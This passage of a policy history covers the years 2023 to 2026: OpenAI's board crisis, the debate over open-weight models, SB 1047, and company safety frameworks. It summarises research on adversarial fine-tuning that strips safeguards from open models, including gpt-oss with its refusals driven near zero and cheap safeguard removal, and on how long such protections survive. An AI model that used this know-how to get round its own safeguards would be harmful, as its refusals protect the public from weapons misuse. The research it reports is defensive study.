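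Altman complained to Toner about the paper. The New York Times reported that he thought it endangered OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, and that criticism from a director carried particular weight. Toner defended the paper as academic work. On 17 November the board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and Toner left the board.

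The paper was at most a contributing cause of Altman's firing. Toner said in a 2024 interview that after it appeared, Altman lied to other directors to push her out, but that they were already seriously discussing whether to fire him. Some of the directors' distrust concerned releases. The journalist Keach Hagey reported that Altman told the board an internal safety panel had approved three contested additions to GPT-4, but Toner found that it had approved only one. Hagey also reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval.

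A law firm that reviewed the firing for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The two accounts are compatible, because directors can doubt what a chief executive tells them about safety reviews without wanting to stop a particular product. Unlike the signatories of an open letter, the directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but the employees could move to Microsoft and leave the board with little to control.

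## Open model weights and the evidence on risk, 2023 to 2025

### Llama and the reply from the open camp

Open weights spread while critics and defenders of the pause letter argued about training. On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model whose weights researchers and officials could apply to download. Someone leaked the weights on 3 March. Meta at first tried to remove the copies, but on 18 July it released Llama 2 for anyone to download. By 2024 Meta counted nearly 350 million downloads of Llama models, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*.

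Özcan and colleagues describe Meta's support for open weights as ideological, but they also list commercial reasons for a developer to give a model away. Other companies build on a free model, which can raise demand for the developer's other products. Meta earned its money from advertising, so it gave up less revenue by releasing its weights than OpenAI would have. Some developers also believe that public scrutiny finds safety problems that internal testing misses.

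Some people in the AI safety community were appalled by the idea of open-sourcing AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky called it "sheer catastrophe", and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, expected that within a few years everyone would see that it "is just not wise". Supporters of openness replied in October 2023, around the time of the UK's AI Safety Summit, with a statement coordinated by Mozilla and Columbia University and signed by more than 1,800 people. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) quotes the statement's central claim, that in AI safety "openness is an antidote not a poison".

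### The case for withholding some models

A month before the Mozilla statement, Elizabeth Seger of the Centre for the Governance of AI and her co-authors had published *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They accepted that open release had done more good than harm so far, and that existing models arguably did not pose the most extreme dangers. They worried that models might soon help someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure.

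Seger's group rested their argument on a difference between AI and ordinary software. When programmers publish source code, defenders usually gain more than attackers, because people find and fix flaws and users install the fixes. The group expected the release of capable models to favour attackers instead. An attacker with the weights can disable safeguards, add dangerous abilities and study the model for weaknesses. Defenders need a lot of time and money to research a model's flaws, and often find no simple repair. Even when a developer issues a better version, nobody has to switch to it, and attackers have good reason to keep using the old one.

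Seger and her co-authors thought developers could get many of the benefits of openness without publishing a model, for example by giving auditors deep access to it. They wanted developers to consider, before each release, what a model could do once modified, and governments to enforce safety measures through liability, licensing or fines where the stakes were high. They also expected that some withheld models would become safe to publish as society's defences improved. But they gave no measurable threshold for "too risky", and no evidence available in 2023 could settle their claim because it was about future models.

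### Marginal risk, step by step

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) covers only marginal risk, the harm that open models add to what web search, ordinary software and closed models already make possible. It proposes six steps for assessing any kind of misuse and tries them on software that searches automatically for security flaws. Several of its 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta, EleutherAI and Hugging Face.

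| Step | Question | Answer for automated flaw-finding, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who might do what, and with what resources? | Lone hackers, small groups or states could find flaws to exploit |
| Existing risk | How bad is the problem without open models? | Already serious: an attacker needs one flaw, a defender must deal with all of them, and skilled attackers have automated tools |
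| Existing defences | What limits the harm now? | Layered security, defenders' own searches, and rewards for reporting flaws |
| Marginal risk | What do open models add? | No known case of successful malicious use; closed models may not prevent it either, because attackers and defenders make similar requests |
| New defences | How easily can society adapt? | Defenders can use the same models and have better access to their own systems |
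| Uncertainty | What does the answer assume? | Defenders keep the better tools and invest in them, and stronger models do not upset the balance |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low, but they reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop and older AI tools had long made such images possible, but open image models ran on an ordinary laptop and let people with no expertise depict a specific person. Images made with these models had already harmed victims. Withdrawing the models was no longer feasible, so Kapoor and colleagues favoured acting against versions tailored for abuse and the sites that spread the images.

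They also applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete, including the Seger group's discussion of cyberattacks. They acknowledged that an incomplete study can still be right, but such a study doesn't show that open models increase the risk. Part of the disagreement arose because researchers were addressing different steps. One would show that a model could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, and another would reply that the same information was on the internet.

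The method has limits, some of which its designers listed. It cannot weigh the benefits of a release against the harm, and it misses dangers nobody has thought of. Its answers also go out of date. The low estimate for cyberattacks assumed that better models would not upset the balance between attack and defence, an assumption that was more plausible in early 2024 than two years later.

### The US government decides to wait

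In an executive order of October 2023, President Biden asked the Commerce Department what to do about open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the department, handled the request, received 332 public comments and published its report on 30 July 2024. California's legislature was then debating SB 1047, a safety bill that many developers of open models opposed.

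NTIA considered restricting open weights, monitoring them, or accepting and promoting openness, and chose monitoring. Its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) adopts the marginal-risk approach and concludes that the evidence could not show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. NTIA wanted the government to fund research, set indicators and thresholds for danger, and compel audits if necessary, so that it could restrict some models later. It also wanted officials to measure how long open models take to match closed ones.

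That delay determines how much warning a government gets. If closed models acquire a dangerous ability first, officials can study it before it appears in a model anyone can download. But NTIA conceded that, without better research and monitoring, the government might not have enough evidence to justify a restriction until after someone had released the model. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025.

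### DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss

The delay between closed models and comparable open ones was already shrinking. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated it at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model trained to reason through problems before answering. Özcan and colleagues considered R1 comparable to a closed model that OpenAI announced at about the same time.

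After an update in May, R1 scored higher on general benchmarks than Claude Opus 4, a closed model that Anthropic had just released with extra safeguards. Anthropic had been unable to rule out that Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. General benchmarks do not measure that ability, so R1 may have been less dangerous than its scores suggest. But Anthropic's safeguards could not prevent harm from a rival's model with similar ability and fewer safeguards.

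OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, on 5 August 2025, as The Decoder noted. It had postponed the release over safety concerns. The larger of the two models nearly matched o4-mini, one of OpenAI's closed models, according to the company's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025).

Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, studied how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the larger model. They assumed the attacker could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. The model's refusals of unsafe requests fell almost to zero, with no loss of general ability.

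The altered model beat o3, a stronger closed model, on only one of OpenAI's biology tests, by one point. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" risk level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the altered model roughly equalled o3 and scored 3 to 5 points more than R1 with web browsing. It did worse than o3 in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models but would not substantially advance them.

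This was a fairly demanding test, covering both the worst-case modifications that worried Seger's group and the comparison with existing models that Kapoor's group wanted. But comparing gpt-oss with o3 may have made it look safer than it was. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, because they assumed attackers could get round the public version's safeguards. If those safeguards worked reasonably well, gpt-oss gave attackers more than the comparison implies. On the other hand, the researchers did not give rival open models the same harmful training, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do with those models. OpenAI also set the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the release decision.

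Other developers have published even less. In 2026, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues wrote in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that they knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported tests of harmful fine-tuning before release. By then people were downloading the larger gpt-oss model more than 3 million times a month.

### Whether safeguards survive

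In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model it hosts, after outsiders found that the update flattered users and encouraged self-harm. People who run a downloaded model can ignore withdrawals and fixes like this and leave out any external filter, so the only lasting protection is what the developer built into the weights.

That protection has been weak. Most methods train a finished model to refuse harmful requests or to suppress dangerous knowledge. Their inventors often report that a safeguard withstands thousands of steps of hostile training, each a small adjustment to the weights. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attack the same safeguards, the best have lasted only several hundred steps. Users can also damage safeguards by accident while adapting a model for an ordinary purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that attackers may use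 an open model to discover weaknesses in similar closed ones.

A newer approach keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. A more selective version, which used a second program to check suspicious documents, needed less than 1% of the computing power used for training. Many of the researchers worked at the UK's AI Security Institute or at EleutherAI.

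The filtered models performed as well as the others on unrelated subjects but poorly on the filtered one. Their performance on that subject stayed poor through 10,000 steps of training meant to undo the filtering, which used 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. Earlier safeguards had lasted less than a tenth as long. Harmless training on encyclopedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge either, although it quickly undid an older method.

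Filtering gave incomplete protection. A filtered model could answer dangerous questions if someone supplied a text containing the answers, as a search tool might. Adding an older safeguard blocked this, but no combination of safeguards withstood further training and supplied texts together. O'Brien and colleagues also tried training the models on false biology, which did not help.

The models were small, and the test questions covered harmless knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 training steps is not many for an attacker who already has the equipment. They think expert training data may be harder to get, since a harmless research dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make, but nobody has established how much this would hinder an attacker.

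Partial filtering may achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets used to train gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which was trained without that reduction. Casper and colleagues think filtering works better for whole scientific fields than for general behaviour such as toxicity. They do not know whether it can limit hacking, because attacking and defending computer systems require much the same knowledge.

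In November 2025, the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) described protections for open models as still immature. Nine months later, Casper and colleagues listed 16 unsolved technical problems, including how to test a model against the many ways people can alter it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes filtering and worst-case tests among the work researchers should do next.

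### What open developers gain

Much safety research depends on open weights, and R1 gave outsiders a model near the frontier to examine. Kapoor and colleagues add that companies regularly retire closed models, which can make it impossible to repeat an experiment.

In November 2024 Mozilla and Columbia brought more than 45 people to San Francisco for the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety. The resulting paper has authors from Meta, Google DeepMind, Hugging Face and the AI Now Institute, among others. François and colleagues argue that safety depends on the whole system at least as much as on the model. A company building a medical service, for instance, may want to choose its own filters, adapt them to its patients' languages, and know that no supplier will change the model after the company has tested it.

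François and colleagues also cite the US cybersecurity agency's observation that security specialists generally think publishing their tools helps defenders more than attackers, many of whom would get the tools anyway. Seger's group doubted that this would hold for highly capable AI. The convening's proposals mostly help developers who want a safe product, and would do little to stop someone who downloads a model to misuse it. François and colleagues acknowledge other gaps, such as a shortage of safety tests in many languages.

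Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, studied people who run models on their own machines. They collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments written between March 2023 and January 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum. They used software to sort the posts by topic, then analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments closely. Members valued privacy, freedom to experiment, and a model that a company could not suddenly alter or withdraw. Some wanted to escape restrictions they considered censorship. Complicated software put members off, as did closed models' better performance, for example in languages other than English.

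Forum members disagreed about what counts as open. Purists wanted the training data and code, so that others could rebuild the model, or insisted on a traditional open-source licence. Pragmatists were content with weights they could use. One researcher complained that nobody could replicate a single paper "since transformers", the 2017 design behind most language models. The study describes enthusiasts on one forum, and businesses may care more about cost. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* cites two studies that found open models 70% to 90% cheaper to use than equally capable closed ones.

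Some supporters of openness think open weights alone deliver less than people expect. In *If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) point out that Meta's licence is revocable and that few people can afford to run the largest models. They also say that open models are often less safe than closed ones, because volunteers and underfunded groups cannot keep up the necessary testing. They want governments to pay for public computing and institutions to maintain open models.

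### Tiered release

Özcan and colleagues proposed in July 2025 that a model's openness should depend on how safe its developer can show it to be. Most models would stay open. If a model crossed a danger threshold but was valuable to science, only approved researchers could download it, much as the UK Biobank vets people who want its health data. Others could experiment in a protected environment without receiving the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these arrangements, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

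In November 2026 an open developer helped write a detailed version. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, come from Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the company behind the GLM models. They divide models into three zones:

- **Green:** the developer publishes the weights, because the risk would stay acceptable even if someone removed the safeguards.
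- **Yellow:** the developer releases the model in stages, restricts it to vetted users or offers it through a hosted service while assessing the weights.
- **Red:** the developer suspends the release.

Tse and colleagues would judge a model by what a well-funded attacker could turn it into, and would set a lower threshold for dangerous abilities in open models than in closed ones. Their framework leaves out the danger of AI escaping human control because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Z.AI had already staged the release of GLM-5.3 because the model could be used for both attack and defence. Vetted security partners tested it first, then other users got access through a hosted service, and Z.AI released the weights last.

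The yellow zone's restrictions may not hold, as the LLaMA leak showed. If a developer discovers after publication that a model belongs in the red zone, Tse and colleagues can suggest only defences elsewhere in society. They also warn that small risks accumulate. If ten successive releases each made some attack 5% easier than before, the attack would end up 63% easier than at the start. They want developers to review the cumulative trend from time to time, though each developer would still classify its own models.

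Tse and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on how to manage the risks of open models. Both sides could probably accept worst-case tests and comparisons with existing models, which OpenAI used for gpt-oss. They have not agreed on how much added risk is tolerable, who should decide, or what a developer should do when the tests are inconclusive. Seger's group leaned towards waiting in such cases, whereas NTIA would allow release until there was stronger evidence of harm.

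## California's SB 1047, 2024

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, when Congress had passed no frontier AI law. The bill would have legally required safety tests that several labs had promised voluntarily. Its sponsors were the youth group Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, headed by Dan Hendrycks. The state Senate approved it 32 to 1 in May.

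### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. In June 2024 the most advanced models had used roughly a tenth of that computing power, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024). A company that fine-tuned a covered model would have become the developer of a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million.

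The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", which covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from an AI system acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct would be a crime for a person, and other harms of similar gravity. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so the bill included a version of marginal risk.

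Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut down every copy the developer controlled, and publish a safety plan, leaving out trade secrets and anything dangerous to reveal. The developer could write the plan itself but had to explain in it how it would test the model and when it would shut the model down. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance every year. Developers also had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

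The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. For a model just above the threshold, that meant up to $10 million and then $30 million, plus any damages. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would consider how the developer's safety plan compared with those of similar companies.

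The bill barred companies from retaliating against employees who reported dangerous models to the state, even if the company had broken no law. An Assembly committee expanded this protection in June, after current and former staff of OpenAI and Google complained that existing whistleblower law mostly covered reports of illegal acts. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI that year. He thought the bill would have prevented Microsoft's unapproved test of an OpenAI model in India, or led somebody to report it, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

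### What changed over the summer

The version that passed the Senate in May also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Better algorithms would have brought smaller and smaller models under the bill, so Wiener dropped this test in June and added the $100 million minimum. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* pointed out that this concession might eventually exempt a dangerous model, because labs were learning to train better models for less money.

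In July Anthropic (2024) told the legislature that it could not support the bill as written. It objected most to penalties for an inadequate safety plan when no harm had occurred. It argued that nobody yet knew the best practices and that its own policy had turned out to be ambiguous in many places when the company first applied it to a product. Anthropic wanted companies to write their own plans and face liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe.

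Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) objected to the vague standard of "reasonable assurance" and to the burden on open-source developers. Wiener amended the bill again on 15 August. Calvin lists the main changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

| Subject | Before | After | Who had asked or objected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil penalties | Possible without any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat | Anthropic |
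| Duty of care | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care", a familiar legal standard | Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing agency and a nine-member board | Anthropic |
| Lying to the state | Perjury, a crime | Civil liability | Anthropic and start-up founders |
| Fine-tuning | Threshold based on computing power alone | Spending of $10 million also required | Anthropic and open-source developers |
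| Prices for models and computing | Uniform, published price lists | No requirement | Anthropic and start-ups |

Wiener refused some of Anthropic's other requests. He kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days, and the requirement that cloud companies check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

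Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) judged that the limit on lawsuits before harm occurred had made the bill significantly less protective. The state's one remaining way to act early was for the attorney general to ask a court for an injunction. Anthropic thought even this power could lead to overreach.

On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the new version of the bill was about halfway between the original and the one it had proposed. The company thought the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs" but was "not certain of this". The sponsors had given up much of the bill's enforcement power to satisfy Anthropic, but the company did not endorse it.

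### Supporters and opponents

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig called the bill "the bare minimum". In their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they stressed that the bill required no licence and let companies assess their own risks. They argued that if the dangers were science fiction, as some investors said, companies should not mind being accountable for preventing them. They also doubted that labs would leave California, since the law would apply to anyone doing business there, wherever they were based.

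Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, also supported the bill, as its sponsors noted in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). He had long wanted governments to regulate AI like other products that might endanger the public.

About 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a statement supporting the bill in September, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They thought testing for severe harms was feasible and that the strongest models might soon make biological weapons easier to get. Current staff of OpenAI, Google and Meta who signed were contradicting their employers, while Anthropic's staff went only a little further than their company had in supporting the bill.

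OpenAI (2024) argued that federal agencies should handle weapons risks as a matter of national security, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener replied that the company had not criticised a single provision. This was nearly true, since OpenAI's letter objected mainly to who would enforce the rules. A year earlier, Sam Altman had asked Congress for licensing, a much stricter measure. It was consistent for OpenAI to want a federal law and oppose a state one, but no federal law was close to passing.

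Meta complained that the bill imposed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and required compliance with standards that did not exist, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Google warned that California would become one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. More than 130 start-up founders signed a letter, circulated by the investor Y Combinator, claiming that programmers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. This was wrong even before Wiener removed the criminal penalty, because the penalty was for perjury, which requires a deliberate lie.

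Three prominent AI researchers outside the AI safety community opposed the bill. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford argued that no developer can rule out every misuse and that the bill ignored existing problems, according to heise online's *Godmother of AI worries about Californian AI law*. Andrew Ng, who had founded the Google Brain research group, said he would struggle to know what compliance required. The third was Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who was already sceptical about catastrophic risk. The safety community was less divided over the bill than AI researchers in general, and its main disagreement was between the sponsors and the two labs, Anthropic and OpenAI.

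### Liability for modified models

Li and other critics said the shutdown requirement would kill open-source AI, because a developer cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. Gary Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that, as he understood it, the duty ended once a model left the developer's control. The June text gave some support to both readings. It limited the duty to copies, modified or not, that the developer controlled, but it also required the ability to shut down "a covered model" without that limit. The August amendments resolved the ambiguity by adding the limit there too.

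Liability was harder to settle. The bill required developers to take reasonable care that neither their model nor its "derivatives," which included some copies modified by other people, caused critical harm. According to Brookings, a determined user could remove the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Understanding AI concluded in July that a company might be able to comply only by keeping its weights private. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought the law should work that way, because any release it stopped should not have happened.

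Opponents compared a model to an ordinary tool. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face pointed out that the maker of a word processor cannot promise that nobody will write a ransom note with it. Anthropic agreed that a laptop manufacturer should not be held responsible for a terrorist's plans, but saw AI as different because a developer can train a model to refuse. This is a good argument for holding the developer of a closed model responsible, but it is weaker for an open model, whose users can remove the refusals.

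It was also unclear when responsibility should pass to whoever modified a model. Under the June text, the original developer was responsible for any copy that someone had fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power needed to train a covered model. The Assembly committee doubted that anyone could guarantee safety across such a wide range of modifications. OpenAI said that fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens could begin to change a model's behaviour, whereas GPT-4 was reportedly trained on 13 trillion.

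The August amendments made clear that people who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have no duties. This protected small developers who adapted Meta's models, but not Meta itself. Calvin, whose organisation sponsored the bill, explained that the original developer would be liable only if its model had materially helped the attacker. If the attacker could have built a dangerous model from scratch just as easily, the developer would not be responsible.

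Under the bill, a developer could still have been liable for what strangers did with its model if releasing it had been unreasonable and the model had contributed significantly to the harm. Brookings thought a jury might find that publishing a dangerous model without restrictions showed a lack of reasonable care, but noted that existing negligence law might already lead to the same result. The bill did not specify whether a court should weigh a model's benefits, such as helping defenders find security flaws, against the harm it enabled.

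The bill's wording also left unclear whether it covered copies altered for a few dollars, which were the ones people feared most. Its definition of a derivative mentioned copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million, so a lawyer could have argued that copies altered for less were excluded. That argument might have failed, because the safety plan had to address the removal of safeguards in any case, but settling the question would have taken a lawsuit.

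### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on 28 August and the Senate agreed 30 to 9 the next day, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopedia entry. Newsom (2024) vetoed it on 29 September. The Assembly vote was six short of the two-thirds majority needed to override the veto.

Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by cost and computing power. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, without considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. But he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and he rejected the view that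 only the federal government could act.

Newsom's first objection, that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, identified a real weakness. Wiener had made it worse in June by adding a $100 million minimum training cost to satisfy critics. The bill let an agency revise the computing threshold every year from 2027, but not remove the cost minimum. The second objection, that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, is less convincing, because a general chatbot is more likely to help someone design a pathogen than an AI system used in a high-risk setting such as a hospital.

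### Expert disagreement and industry pressure

Opponents of the bill used the disagreement among experts to argue against it. Nine days after Li's article appeared in August, eight Democratic members of Congress from California urged Newsom to veto the bill. Their letter and a statement by Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, both cited Li prominently, according to Lovely, in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two of the eight, wrote that there was "significant disagreement within the AI safety field" over scope and definitions, and that the evidence could not support such a restrictive law.

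The dispute between safety and ethics researchers also surfaced in the debate over the bill. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Zoe Lofgren complained that the bill concentrated on hypothetical dangers and largely ignored discrimination, misinformation and fake sexual images. She and Anna Eshoo later said that congressional testimony by Emily Bender, a critic of the 2023 pause letter, contradicted the bill's assumptions. Newsom mentioned in his veto message that he had just signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" of AI.

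Still, California's legislators passed the bill after hearing the experts disagree. Newsom had his own reasons for caution. In May, three months before Li's article, he warned that over-regulating could put California in a "perilous position", and he began the case in his veto message by noting that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Meta, Google, OpenAI and many investors had told him or the legislature that the bill would harm the industry.

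Expert opinion on the bill is hard to separate from industry pressure. Fortune (2024) reported that Li's start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million, and Lovely names Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill, as one of the start-up's backers. Politicians who quoted Li as an independent scientist left out this connection, though it does not show that money shaped her views.

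The split probably made the veto easier to defend but was not the main reason for it. If the experts had been united, Newsom could not have argued that the science was unsettled, but the companies would have had the same interests and he would still have feared losing them. Firmer support from Anthropic might have mattered more than another professor's signature, because it would have shown that a frontier lab in San Francisco was willing to operate under the law.

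Newsom then asked a group of academics and other experts, led by Li, for advice on new rules. In their June 2025 report, they recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices. They also favoured outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents, all of which SB 1047 had contained in some form. Anthropic described the group's approach as "trust but verify" and endorsed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which applied that approach by requiring disclosure instead of prescribing technical measures.

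## Company safety commitments, 2023 to 2026

The largest AI companies began making voluntary safety commitments in 2023, the year before California legislators considered SB 1047. By 2026, the strictest of these commitments, Anthropic's promise to stop developing models if it could not make them safe, had become conditional on what its competitors did.

### Shared promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. They agreed, among other things, to test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, share information about risks with governments and each other, protect unreleased weights from theft, and report publicly on what their models could do. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies said they would keep these promises until regulation covered the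 same issues, but nobody set up a way to monitor them, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

Companies with opposite release strategies could sign the White House voluntary commitments of July 2023 because the wording was loose. Meta could sign even though it had put Llama 2 online three days earlier, because the security commitment covered only proprietary and unreleased weights.

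Later that month Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and sharing information about threats. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum gave its members a way to share information, as they had promised, but it has no authority to delay a member's release.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and to set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The signatories included the open-weight developers Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai). Each company would set its own thresholds, so two companies could keep the promise and still make opposite decisions about similar models.

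### How an if-then policy works

The Seoul promise followed a design that Anthropic had introduced in September 2023 with its first Responsible Scaling Policy. If a model reaches a specified capability, the company must have specified safeguards in place before developing it further or deploying it. People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still accept such a rule, because a sceptic who thinks no model will reach the threshold expects to lose nothing by agreeing.

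Biological weapons are the best-developed example. Anthropic's threshold is a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon. The company tests each new model for this ability. If it cannot rule the ability out, it has to apply a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These include programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content, and tighter security against theft of the model's weights. Under the original policy, Anthropic would have had to wait if the protections were not ready. It first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.

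Anthropic hoped that its policy would start a "race to the top", in which companies competed to have better safeguards, and that governments would eventually turn the results into law (Anthropic, 2026). Part of this happened. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, counts 11 companies that followed Anthropic's example. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require large developers to publish such frameworks.

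### Clauses about rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework. It wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI would also keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

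A reasonable argument for such a clause rests on marginal risk, since strict safeguards prevent less harm if criminals can get the same help from a careless rival's model. The clause may also make a careful lab more willing to make commitments in the first place. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions. The fourth condition is also a weak limit if the rival has almost no safeguards, because a company can exceed that standard with little effort.

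Fortune (2025) reported immediate criticism of the clause and of a change that made testing for disinformation voluntary. The Decoder noted that the update came shortly after reports that OpenAI had sharply shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

Anthropic made an exception for rivals before OpenAI did. Its 2023 policy had a narrow one for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, six months before OpenAI's update, Anthropic widened the exception, saying it might lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Unlike OpenAI's clause, which required an actual release, Anthropic's could apply to a model that did not exist yet. If Anthropic lowered its safeguards, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger, including that from its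 own models, and to press the US government to act.

Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned earlier commitments to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

### What Anthropic changed in 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0. The table compares what it had promised before with what it promised afterwards.

| Version | When Anthropic would hold back | Exception or limit |
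|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever it could not meet the safeguards its models required | An extreme emergency caused by another developer |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Same as before | A competitor passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | When it has a clear lead, or when all relevant competitors can show that they have contained catastrophic risk | Applies only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could greatly speed up AI research |
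| 3.4, July 2026 | Same as 3.0 | Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases |

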